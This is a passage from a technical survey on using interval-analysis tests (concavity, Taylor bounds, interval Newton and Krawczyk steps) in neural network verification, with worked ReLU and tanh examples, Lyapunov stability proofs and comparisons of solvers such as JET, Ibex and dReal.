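The other descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected do not mention using an output condition to shrink the input region. PyRAT and Agate also bisect inputs, so they may use the cutoff test only to discard whole boxes.

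## The concavity test on ReLU and smooth networks

Hansen's concavity test discards a box if a diagonal second derivative is negative throughout it. In this form, the test never discards a box for a ReLU network, because the margin function is piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are zero inside each piece and don't exist at the kinks.

A ReLU network can still curve downwards, but all of its curvature is at the kinks, where the slope jumps. Consider the tent-shaped function

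m(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The function is zero up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to zero at x = 1. On [−0.25, 0.25], its lowest value is 0.75, at the two ends. On this interval the first unit is always active, the second is unstable and the third is always inactive, so the slope interval is 1 − 2·[0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Because this contains zero, the monotonicity test has no effect.

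### A weaker test for ReLU networks

Concavity can be defined without derivatives. A function is concave along an input if, on every line parallel to that input's axis, its graph never falls below the segment between any two of its points. Within a box, the function's lowest value on each such line is at one end, so its minimum over the box lies on one of two opposite faces. A verifier could therefore replace the box with those two faces, as ReluVal does when an input is monotone. This rule follows from the definition of concavity and is not a published method.

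Deleting a box because the margin is concave on it would not be safe. Suppose the margin is −1 everywhere, so every point is a counterexample. A constant function is concave on every box, so a verifier using this rule would delete the whole region and report that the property holds. Hansen's test avoids this error because it requires a strictly negative second derivative, and a constant's second derivative is zero.

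Deletion is safe if the margin is concave along an input and also has a positive slope along that input everywhere on the lower face and a negative slope everywhere on the upper one. The margin is then not constant along any line in that direction, so its minimum cannot lie strictly between the faces. The minimum also cannot lie on a face that is inside the search region, because moving outwards from there lowers the margin. As with the monotonicity test, the verifier has to treat a unit as unstable if its input touches zero on the face. The tent passes, with slopes of 1 at −0.25 and −1 at 0.25, while a constant function fails.

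In a network with one hidden layer, the margin is concave on a box if every unstable ReLU has a negative output weight. Stable units are linear on the box, and an unstable ReLU is convex, so a negative weight makes its term concave. The tent meets this condition because its only unstable unit has a weight of −2. If signs were random, the chance that ten unstable units all had negative weights would be 1 in 1,024, so the rule would apply mainly to small boxes with few unstable units. Deeper networks need similar sign conditions at every layer.

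On many of those boxes, linear bounds already give the same answer. For the tent, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 0.25)/2 on the interval, and substituting this gives m ≥ 0.75, the true minimum. With two inputs, the new rule can do better. Let

m(x, y) = 1.5 + x − ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x − y)

on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Both units are unstable, both derivative intervals are [−1, 1], and the linear lower bound is −0.5. Cutting either input in half still leaves a lower bound of about −0.17. But the margin is concave along both inputs, so its minimum is at a corner. It is 0.5 at all four corners, and these four evaluations prove the property.

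### A smooth example

On smooth networks, the test works as Hansen intended. A tanh version of the tent is

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1),

again on [−0.25, 0.25]. The derivative of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), which lies in about [0.280, 0.597] for both units. The derivative of f therefore lies in [−0.316, 0.316]. This interval is exact, so the monotonicity test would fail however tight the bounds were.

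The second derivative of tanh(z) is −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)), which is negative for positive z and positive for negative z. The first unit's input is always positive, so it contributes between −0.758 and −0.476 to the second derivative of f. The second unit's input is always negative, but its output weight is −1, so its contribution has the same range. Their sum lies in about [−1.52, −0.95] and is negative throughout the box, so the concavity test can discard the box if the box is well inside the search region.

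Suppose the margin is f − 1.3. Plain interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.03, so the cutoff test cannot discard the box, although the smallest margin on it is 0.18. A verifier with linear bounds would not need the concavity test here. Both terms of f are concave on the interval, so the straight line joining each term's endpoints is a lower bound for that term, and the sum of the two lines gives the true minimum. The concavity test is more likely to help when there are several inputs or some of the units curve upwards.

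### Bounding the second derivatives of a network

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive a formula for the Hessian of a deep network. It has one term for each hidden layer, and every term contains the activation function's second derivative σ″. With a single hidden layer, the diagonal entry for input j is

hⱼⱼ = Σₖ vₖ wₖⱼ² σ″(zₖ),

where zₖ is the input to unit k, wₖⱼ is the unit's weight for input j, and vₖ is its output weight. Since squares are never negative, the sign of each term depends only on vₖ and σ″(zₖ). Once a verifier has bounded the inputs to the units, it can bound all the diagonal entries with little more work. In deeper networks the formula also contains products of the layers' Jacobians, so the bounds take more work and become looser.

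Singla and Feizi used the formula to look for the adversarial example nearest to an image, rather than to exclude boxes. Finding the distance to that example is a hard minimisation problem because the set of adversarial examples can have a complicated shape. But if the curvature of the margin is bounded, adding a small enough multiple of the margin to the squared distance gives a convex function, whose minimum ordinary descent can find. The result is always a lower bound on the distance and is sometimes provably exact. For MNIST networks with two, three and four layers, the method found the closest adversarial example for 44%, 23% and 20% of images.

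They also penalised curvature during training. Two-layer networks trained this way reached 69.79% certified accuracy, compared with 44.96% for training based on interval bounds. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), by Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, computes curvature bounds layer by layer for deeper networks and uses them for the same two purposes.

The concavity test needs bounds specific to a box, because bounds that hold for all inputs are no use here. The second derivative of tanh takes both signs, so a global upper bound built from it cannot be negative, as Singla and Feizi prove for their two-layer bounds.

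Second derivatives also matter for networks that approximate the solution of a differential equation, because the equation may contain them. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) derives linear upper and lower bounds on a network's partial derivatives to certify how closely the network satisfies its equation. These bounds hold over a given region, but the paper uses them to bound the error rather than to discard parts of the region.

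### Taylor bounds in branch and bound

Some verifiers for smooth networks combine second derivatives with input bisection. In *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) look for the highest output over a box. They expand the network around the centre of each box, using the exact gradient there and a bound on the Hessian to limit the error. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) also use the exact Hessian at the centre and a bound L on how fast the Hessian can change.

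Both papers test a tanh controller for a quadrotor drone with six input variables. The table gives the number of boxes and the running time for each type of bound.

| Paper | Exact information at the centre | Tolerance | Boxes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharifi and Fazlyab | Value | 0.01 | 4.89 million | 679 |
| Sharifi and Fazlyab | Value, gradient | 0.01 | 0.93 million | 386 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Value, gradient | 0.01 | 908,000 | 320 |
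| Entesari and Fazlyab | Value, gradient, Hessian | 0.01 | 120,000 | 109 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Value, gradient | 0.001 | 1.61 million | 555 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Value, gradient, Hessian | 0.001 | 435,000 | 531 |

At the looser tolerance, adding the Hessian reduced the number of boxes by 87% and the time by 66%. At the tighter tolerance, it reduced the number of boxes by 73% but the time by only 4%, which is less than the variation between runs. The time per box also depends on the method for bounding the derivatives. On the quadrotor, Sharifi and Fazlyab halved both the number of boxes and the time by using a slower method that gives tighter bounds. This method saved time overall because it only had to run once, for about seven seconds.

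These bounds resemble Hansen's quadratic Taylor step, except that they only accept or reject whole boxes. They don't use the curvature's sign to exclude a box, so they are not a form of the concavity test. For deep networks, Sharifi and Fazlyab compute a single limit γ on the size of the Hessian, so the curvature could be anything from −γ to γ. Entesari and Fazlyab know the sign at the centre, but their bound replaces negative curvature with zero, and positive curvature only makes the bound looser. In a search for a maximum, Hansen's test would instead use positive curvature along an input to discard the box.

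Their program could run the test with almost no extra computation. Within the box, no entry of the Hessian can differ from its value at the centre by more than LR, where R is the distance from the centre to a corner. If a diagonal entry is greater than LR at the centre, it is positive throughout the box, which rules out an interior maximum. To rule out an interior minimum, the entry must be below −LR. In the tanh example, the second derivative at the centre is −1.279, the third derivative is at most 2.67 in absolute value, and R is 0.25. The second derivative is then at most −0.61 on the whole interval, so the box passes the test. A similar comparison, using the gradient at the centre and a bound on how fast it changes, would give the monotonicity test.

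Entesari and Fazlyab don't describe either test, so it isn't known how many of the 120,000 boxes the tests would remove. The limit L comes from combining worst cases across the layers, and in deep networks it may be so loose that the test rarely succeeds except on very small boxes.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses similar Taylor bounds on a graphics processor. Its networks have a built-in limit on steepness, which also keeps the bounds on higher derivatives small. Its algorithm stops splitting a box once the Taylor lower bound on the margin is at least zero. The bound uses the absolute value of every entry in the Hessian, so it also discards their signs. The algorithm took 0.8 seconds to check that a function of a quadrotor's six variables was positive, while α,β-CROWN took 14. For a robot arm with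 eight variables, they took 9 and 11 seconds respectively.

*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* uses an interval Hessian to compute a lower bound on the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue, which limits how strongly the margin can curve downwards. The verifier then adds a quadratic term that makes the margin convex and is never positive within the box, so the minimum of the sum is a valid lower bound on the margin. For the tanh example, the term 0.76(x² − 0.0625) would raise the lower bound on f from 1.270 to about 1.476, close to the true minimum of 1.483. But the second derivative's interval is entirely negative here, so a verifier could discard an interior box without computing this bound.

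None of these programs appears to discard a box because of the sign of the function's curvature there. For ReLU networks, the reason is mathematical. For smooth networks, any obstacle seems to be practical, and Entesari and Fazlyab's program already has the quantities the test needs.

### Verification near an equilibrium

Second derivatives matter most in proofs that a control system is stable around an equilibrium, a state where it stays at rest. Such a proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. If the property to verify is that V decreases as the system moves, the margin is V's rate of decrease, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive away from it.

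No valid lower bound can be positive on a box that contains the equilibrium, however small the box is. Nearby boxes are difficult too. Suppose the margin is x² − xy + y², with the equilibrium at the origin. On [h, 2h] × [h, 2h], interval arithmetic gives [−2h², 7h²], although the smallest margin is h². Halving h shrinks these bounds but doesn't change their signs. Further bisection would settle this box, but cutting the box that contains the origin always produces another one with the same problem, so the search never ends. The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN are not tight enough near an equilibrium, although Li and colleagues explain that they often are once the boxes are tiny.

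Hansen's monotonicity and concavity tests can't remove the box around the equilibrium either, because the margin has its minimum there. But strict convexity can prove the property. If the margin and its gradient are zero at the origin, and the margin curves upwards in every direction throughout a ball around it, then the margin is positive everywhere else in the ball. In the example, the Hessian has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), so its eigenvalues are 1 and 3. They don't shrink towards zero near the origin, so ordinary bounds can establish that they're positive.

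Jun Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, applies this idea with α,β-CROWN. The network approximates a Lyapunov function that should decrease at a chosen rate ω(x), and the residual r(x) is the error in that rate. To prove |r(x)| ≤ εω(x), Liu splits the region in two:

1. Outside a small ball around the equilibrium, α,β-CROWN checks the inequality directly.
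2. Inside the ball, both sides of the inequality tend to zero. If ω(x) is at least α‖x‖² there, it is enough to prove that the norm of the Hessian of r is at most 2εα. Taylor's theorem then gives |r(x)| ≤ εα‖x‖², as long as r and its gradient are zero at the equilibrium. A small correction to the network ensures that they are.

For an inverted pendulum and a network with 400 hidden units, this proved in about two minutes that the residual was at most 0.0033% of ω. The ball had a radius of 0.1. A smaller radius made the direct check harder, and a larger one made the Hessian check harder.

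An older method needs only first derivatives of the system. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) splits the system's motion into a linear part Ax and a remainder g(x), and finds a quadratic function xᵀPx that decreases under the linear part. The remainder does not spoil this if 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖², where r is now a fixed number. Both sides vanish at the origin again. The solver dReal, which uses interval arithmetic with a numerical tolerance, may therefore report a false counterexample close to the origin. The paper uses the mean value theorem to replace the condition with

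2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r,

where Dg is the Jacobian of the remainder. Near the origin, the left side tends to zero while the right side stays fixed, so there is room for loose bounds.

For the pendulum in the paper, r is 0.9999. The only nonzero entry of Dg is cos x₁ − 1, and computing P shows that the left side is at most about 0.975. The condition therefore holds for every state, not just near the equilibrium, and dReal proved it in under a millisecond. For other systems, a neural Lyapunov function extends the proof outwards. It only has to show that the system eventually enters the region covered by the quadratic function. The tool described in *LyZNet* (2024) automates this local analysis.

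Other papers divide the problem in similar ways. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) first derives a neighbourhood of the origin where V must decrease, then verifies the property around sampled training points. For systems with random noise, *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the Hessian of V's expected rate of change, which is −2Q at the origin for a chosen positive definite matrix Q. The corresponding margin has Hessian 2Q there, so it curves upwards. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) divides the system's motion by a power of the distance from the origin to keep the leading terms from vanishing, then bounds what remains. It uses a solver only further out.

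Wei and colleagues exclude a small ball around the equilibrium. This is reasonable for the decrease condition because their systems are subject to constant disturbances and may never settle exactly at the equilibrium. The proof guarantees only that the system ends up close to it. Without disturbances, excluding the ball would leave open whether the system converges.

A ReLU Lyapunov function V is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature for a Hessian check to use. V must still have its minimum at the equilibrium, and a linear piece can't have a minimum in its interior unless it is constant. *Hyperlyve* (2026) shows that the equilibrium has to be a corner where several linear pieces meet, as the origin is for |x| + |y|. The paper's training method guarantees this by fixing the first layer's biases at zero, so that all of that layer's kinks pass through the origin. Near the origin, each piece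 of V then covers a cone with a constant gradient. If the system is linear, V's rate of decrease at points on any ray within a cone is proportional to their distance from the origin, so checking the rate at one distance is enough for all smaller ones.

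## Interval Newton on neural networks

The interval Newton step is the only one of Hansen's tests that can prove that a box contains exactly one stationary point. On a neural network, it would need the gradient at one point of the box and an interval for every second derivative over the whole box. A network with six inputs has 21 different second derivatives, compared with six first derivatives.

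Much of what interval Newton needs is already available for smooth networks. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) builds an interval version of the Jacobian from intervals for the activation function and its derivative, and proves that it contains every true value. Second derivatives require one more differentiation. The verifier of Wei and colleagues is even closer to interval Newton, since its Taylor bounds already use the gradient and Hessian at the centre of each box and a limit on the third derivatives, which together would be enough for a Newton step.

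### One step on a smooth network

Turning the smooth tent from the concavity test upside down gives a function with a minimum at 0:

m(x) = tanh(x − 1) − tanh(x + 1).

On [−0.25, 0.25], one step works as follows.

1. Choose a point in the interval, here 0.1, and compute the derivative there, which is about 0.1277. (The centre would be an unfair choice, because it happens to be the minimiser.)
2. Bound the second derivative over the whole interval. Interval arithmetic gives about [0.951, 1.516].
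3. By the mean value theorem, any stationary point x satisfies 0.1277 + s(x − 0.1) = 0 for some s in [0.951, 1.516].
4. Solve for x. This gives 0.1 − 0.1277/[0.951, 1.516], or about [−0.034, 0.016].

The new interval is a tenth as wide as the old one. It also lies strictly inside the old one, which proves that there is exactly one stationary point. With one variable, we can check this directly. The derivative always rises, so it can be zero at most once. It is 0.1277 at 0.1 and rises by at least 0.951 × 0.35 ≈ 0.333 between −0.25 and 0.1, so it must be negative at −0.25 and cross zero somewhere in between.

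A second step, taken from the centre of the new interval, narrows it to about [−0.0002, 0.0002]. The width shrinks more than a hundredfold because the second derivative varies much less over the shorter interval. Bisection would take about ten halvings to narrow the original interval this far.

The bounds on the second derivative don't have to be tight. The earlier bound of 2.67 on this function's third derivative puts the second derivative in about [0.61, 1.95]. The first step then gives [−0.109, 0.035], which is still inside the original interval and proves uniqueness.

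A common variant avoids dividing by an interval. According to *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (2020), Rudolf Krawczyk developed it in 1969, and Moore recognised in 1977 that it could prove existence and uniqueness. To find the zeros of a function F in a box X, it computes

K = c − YF(c) + (I − YJ)(X − c),

where c is a point in the box, J contains the derivative of F over the box, Y is an approximate inverse of J's midpoint, and I is the identity matrix. If K lies strictly inside X, there is exactly one zero in X. In the example, F is the derivative of m and K is about [−0.084, 0.077]. This is three times as wide as the Newton result, but it proves the same thing.

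### Gradients that jump

The upside-down ReLU tent equals |x| − 1 on [−0.25, 0.25]. Its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so the gradient's rate of change has no finite bound on this interval. If the verifier uses the entire real line as the interval for the second derivative, the Newton step removes nothing.

But that interval is wider than necessary. In *The "Second Derivative" of a Non-Differentiable Function* (2011), Kubica points out that the gradient of |x| jumps upwards and never falls, so its rate of change lies in [0, ∞]. Expanding at 0.1, where the gradient is 1, gives

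0.1 − 1/[0, ∞] = [−∞, 0.1],

which shrinks the interval to [−0.25, 0.1]. The monotonicity test would remove nothing here without first splitting the interval.

Kearfott had found a way to keep the slopes finite fifteen years earlier, in *Treating Non-Smooth Functions as Smooth Functions in Global Optimization* (1996). The Newton step doesn't need the rate of change of the gradient everywhere. It only needs the slopes of straight lines from the chosen point to other points on the gradient's graph. From 0.1, the steepest such line goes to the jump at zero. It falls by 2 over a distance of 0.1, so its slope is 20. The slopes therefore lie in [0, 20], and the step gives

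0.1 − 1/[0, 20] = [−∞, 0.05].

This leaves [−0.25, 0.05], or 60% of the interval. Expanding at −0.1 as well would remove everything to the left of −0.05. In the preface to *Rigorous Global Search* (1996), Kearfott calls it surprising that interval Newton methods can be effective even for discontinuous functions.

So the step can work on a ReLU network, but it loses its two main advantages, one of which is speed. If the interval shrinks tenfold around the kink, the chosen point moves ten times closer to the jump and the steepest slope becomes ten times larger. The step then removes the same share of the interval as before, whereas on the tanh function it became far more effective.

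The other is the proof of uniqueness. Near the chosen point the gradient of a ReLU network is constant, so zero is always among its possible slopes. Dividing by these slopes therefore gives an unbounded result, which can never lie strictly inside the original interval. The proof can succeed for functions that curve between their kinks. For x² + |x| on [−3, 5], Kubica's second derivative lies in [2, ∞], and one step leaves [−0.5, 1], which is strictly inside. The containment condition fails for Kearfott's example, the larger of 2 − x² and x² on [1, 5], because the step gives [0, 2.7], which extends below 1. The paper nevertheless treats this result as proof that a critical point exists. Shrinking the interval to [1, 2.7] is still valid.

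Kubica also ran an interval optimiser with and without the generalised second derivatives. The table gives the number of bisections for functions built from absolute values, with each variable in [−3, 5.5].

| Function | Variables | First derivatives only | With second derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 24 | 13 |
| Sum of absolute values | 64 | 1,536 | 149 |
| Absolute values with alternating signs | 64 | 800 | 117 |
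| Sum of squares and absolute values | 64 | 1,536 | 128 |

A tenfold saving with 64 variables looks promising for networks, but these functions are unusually easy. Each absolute value involves a single variable, so the equation for one variable doesn't contain the others. A hidden ReLU normally mixes several inputs. For an unstable unit ReLU(x + y), the second derivative with respect to x and the mixed derivative both lie in [0, ∞]. Let t₁ and t₂ be the distances of x and y from the chosen point, and g₁ the first partial derivative there. The equation for x then contains

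g₁ + [0, ∞]·t₁ + [0, ∞]·t₂ = 0.

If t₂ can be positive or negative, the last term can be any number, so every value of t₁ is possible and the step removes nothing. Kearfott's slopes keep this term finite, but it can still be much larger than g₁. Shrinking the box doesn't help, for the same reason as in one dimension.

### When the location of a minimum matters

Smooth networks don't have this problem, but a verifier for them rarely needs to know where the minimum is. Suppose the margin is 1.6 + m(x), with m as above. Its minimum is about 0.077. On [−0.25, 0.25], plain interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.097, which is too low to prove the margin positive. After one Newton step, the bound on the remaining piece is 0.056. If the interval is well inside the search region, the global minimiser cannot be in the part removed, so the verifier needs no further work on this box.

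Two rounds of bisection would also have verified the box, with positive lower bounds on all four pieces. Linear bounds work without either method. The tangents to the two tanh terms at x = 0 have opposite slopes, so they sum to a constant, which is the true minimum of 0.077. If the margin were 3 + m(x), plain interval arithmetic alone would have verified the box immediately. In each case the verifier can stop without locating the minimum. As Li and colleagues describe it, α,β-CROWN's verification mode returns only "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

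The minimiser's location matters when the smallest margin is close to zero. With plain interval arithmetic, the error in the bound is roughly proportional to the width of the box, so if the smallest margin falls by a factor of 100, the boxes around the minimiser must be about 100 times narrower. The region that needs such narrow boxes shrinks by a factor of only about 10 in each direction, because the margin grows with the square of the distance from the minimiser. The verifier then needs about 10 times as many boxes along each input dimension, or a million times as many in total with six inputs. A Newton step could replace most of these boxes with a single small one.

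Better bounds also reduce this problem. On a smooth network, the error of a linear bound usually falls with the square of the box width. The width and the region then shrink at the same rate, so the number of boxes at the finest level stays about the same. The Newton step can therefore save less work in verifiers that use linear bounds, such as α,β-CROWN, than in one based on plain intervals.

Another way to deal with a small margin is to accept a tolerance. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues can report success once its upper and lower bounds on the minimum are within δ of each other, which proves only that the margin is never below −δ. They prove that with their simplest bound, which uses only a limit on the function's steepness, the number of boxes is at most proportional to (1/δ)ⁿ for n inputs. With six inputs, a tolerance ten times smaller could therefore require up to a million times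 as many boxes. This is a worst case, and their higher-order bounds normally do better.

In stability proofs, a uniqueness proof can help verify the box around the equilibrium, which lower bounds alone never can because the margin is zero at the equilibrium. Suppose a Newton step proves that the equilibrium is the margin's only stationary point in a small box, and ordinary bounds prove that the margin is positive on the box's boundary. If the margin were zero or negative anywhere else in the box, it would reach its minimum at an interior point other than the equilibrium. That point would be a second stationary point, which the Newton step has ruled out, so the margin must be positive everywhere in the box except at the equilibrium. Liu's Hessian check near the equilibrium reaches a similar conclusion without a Newton step.

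Some applications need the minimiser itself. Li and colleagues give the example of a controller that plans several moves ahead, using a network to predict how the system will respond. α,β-CROWN's minimisation mode searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost and returns the best one it finds. The Delft engineers had a similar need in 2009, and a Newton step on the gradient would have converged faster near a maximum than their own contraction. Locating the minimiser and maximiser also helps when computing an exact output range, because small boxes around them make both ends of the range more accurate.

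Even in these cases the Newton step can fail. If the function is almost flat in some direction at the minimum, the interval matrix of second derivatives will include a singular matrix unless the bounds are extremely tight, and the step then cannot prove uniqueness. Flat directions are likely in a tanh network when many units are far from zero, where the tanh curve levels off.

### Fixed points and switching times

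Interval Newton is easier to apply to a network's output than to its gradient, because applying it to the output requires only first derivatives of the network. One use is to find a fixed point, a state that a network maps to itself. For example, if a single unit feeds its output back into itself and its state changes from x to tanh(2x), its fixed points are the zeros of x − tanh(2x). On [0.9, 1], the derivative of this function lies in [0.792, 0.859], and its value at 0.95 is about −0.0062. One step gives about [0.957, 0.958]. Because this interval lies inside [0.9, 1], the unit has exactly one fixed point between 0.9 and 1.

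Interval Newton also works on functions with kinks, as long as the slopes on both sides have the same sign. Kearfott finds the zero of |x² − x| − 2x + 2 at x = 1, where the slope jumps from −3 to −1. Starting from [0.7, 1.1], the first step narrows the interval to [0.9966, 1.1], and the third proves that a zero exists. After the first step, each step reduces the width to about a third of its previous value. Convergence is slower than on a smooth function but usually faster than bisection.

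Piecewise-linear networks often don't need Newton's method to find their fixed points. In *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) study networks whose state changes continuously over time. If P of the state variables pass through a ReLU, the state space has 2ᴾ regions, and the system is linear in each. Each region has only one candidate equilibrium, found by solving a set of linear equations, and the candidate is an equilibrium of the network if it lies in that region. With 20 ReLUs there are about a million regions, so Brändle and colleagues suggest adapting a heuristic that checks only some of them.

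They do use interval Newton for another purpose. Within each region they have an exact formula for the state at any time, but it stops being valid when one of the ReLU variables reaches zero and the system enters another region. To simulate the network, they have to find the first time this happens. Each variable is a constant plus a sum of exponentials, such as

z(t) = e^(−2t) − 1.2e^(−t) + 0.32.

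This is positive at t = 0 and at t = 2 but negative between about 0.22 and 0.92. A root finder that checks for opposite signs at the two ends of the interval would miss both crossings. Interval Newton keeps every zero, so it can find the first. On [0.2, 0.25], for example, the derivative of z lies in about [−0.406, −0.231], and one step reduces the interval to [0.2224, 0.2236] and proves that it contains exactly one crossing.

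Their algorithm always examines the earliest remaining interval. It first discards any variable whose range over the interval excludes zero, then applies a Newton step to the others. If this is inconclusive, it bisects the interval. The search ends when the next interval starts later than the earliest crossing found so far. The method is close to Hansen's, and the paper cites his 1981 work with Sengupta. But the only unknown is time, and the equation concerns the network's state, not the gradient of a margin. The algorithm computes what the network does from one starting state, whereas a verifier has to cover a set of them.

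Krawczyk's test is common in computer-assisted proofs about systems other than neural networks. *Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) uses it for a counterexample in reinforcement learning. The test proves that a nine-dimensional box extending 10⁻³⁰ on each side of an approximate solution contains exactly one true solution. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (2026) applies the test to the fixed points of an inference algorithm, and *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (2025) applies it to systems of polynomials. The same test would apply to a smooth recurrent network.

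For a controlled system, it may be enough to know that there is at most one equilibrium. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) combines interval bounds with a partition of the state space to check whether all of a system's trajectories converge towards each other. If they do, the system cannot have two equilibria, because trajectories starting at different equilibria would stay apart. The method can therefore rule out a second equilibrium without finding the first or taking a Newton step.

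### Interval solvers as verifiers

General solvers for equations and inequalities over intervals are the most likely place to find a Newton step in network verification. The documentation for Ibex, a library of such methods, shows how to combine a Newton step with forward-backward propagation. Its example has two equations in two unknowns, which describe circles of radius 1 that cross at two isolated points. The Newton step can shrink a box around either point.

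A verification problem instead asks for an input with a margin of zero or less, which is one inequality in several unknowns. The violations generally fill a region, so there is no isolated point for the Newton step to find. To use the Newton contractor as Hansen did, a verifier would have to add equations setting every partial derivative of the margin to zero. A solver given the network and the property won't add these equations automatically.

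Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, present JET, a solver that runs on graphics processors. JET represents the value of every neuron as a variable, and every operation in the network and the negation of the property as constraints. Its only contractor is forward-backward propagation, which narrows the variables' intervals. JET then tests the midpoint of the box and, if this is not a counterexample, bisects the widest input. It does not use a Newton step or compute derivatives.

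JET's main purpose is to protect proofs from rounding errors. Tsao and Talbot tested it on nine problems from the SAT-ReLU competition benchmark, with a limit of five minutes each. JET found counterexamples for two of the small problems and ran out of time on the other seven, so it never proved that a property holds. NeuralSAT, a verifier that relies on a linear programming solver, settled eight, and Marabou found six counterexamples. But on the two problems JET solved, α,β-CROWN and the graphics-processor version of PyRAT each returned false proofs in at least one run. Tsao and Talbot had turned off the attacks that the verifiers normally run first to search for counterexamples.

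JET's weak results are little evidence against the Newton step, because Tsao and Talbot attribute them to the large number of small constraints and the loose interval bounds, and all nine networks use ReLUs, for which the step is least suitable. They had also planned to compare JET with Ibex, but Ibex crashed on the network problems. On a set of six trigonometric equations, Ibex returned 16 solution boxes. For one solution, the commercial solver Gurobi gave values just outside the corresponding box for three of the six unknowns. The errors were below 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so they would matter only for a margin extremely close to zero.

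The solver dReal, which depends on Ibex, has a longer record on networks and can handle smooth activation functions directly. *Generate and Verify* (2020) applies it to networks for machine perception, including ones with tanh, sigmoid and softmax functions. dReal splits boxes until they reach a fixed precision, and the paper names scalability as the main bottleneck. *LinSyn* (2022) uses dReal for a much smaller task, checking whether a proposed linear bound on a single activation function is valid to within about 10⁻⁷. Another program then uses the bound on the whole network.

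Papers on barrier certificates, functions that prove a system never enters an unsafe region, also use dReal for small parts of a proof or as a baseline. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), a numerical optimiser first looks for a violation in each linear region of the network, and dReal checks the regions only if the optimiser finds no violation. *SEEV* (2024) reports that dReal needed more than three hours for two ReLU barrier functions that its own method verified in 2.5 and 3.3 seconds. Li and colleagues argue that such solvers scale poorly mainly because they make limited use of graphics processors and parallel computation.

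None of these papers describes a Newton step on the gradient of a network. arXiv searches for interval Newton methods in verification, Newton contractors at stationary points, and Krawczyk's method on fixed points also found no verifier that uses one. The searches were brief and did not cover source code, so they may have missed one. The closest match was a recurrent-network simulator by Brändle and colleagues, which applies the step to switching times.
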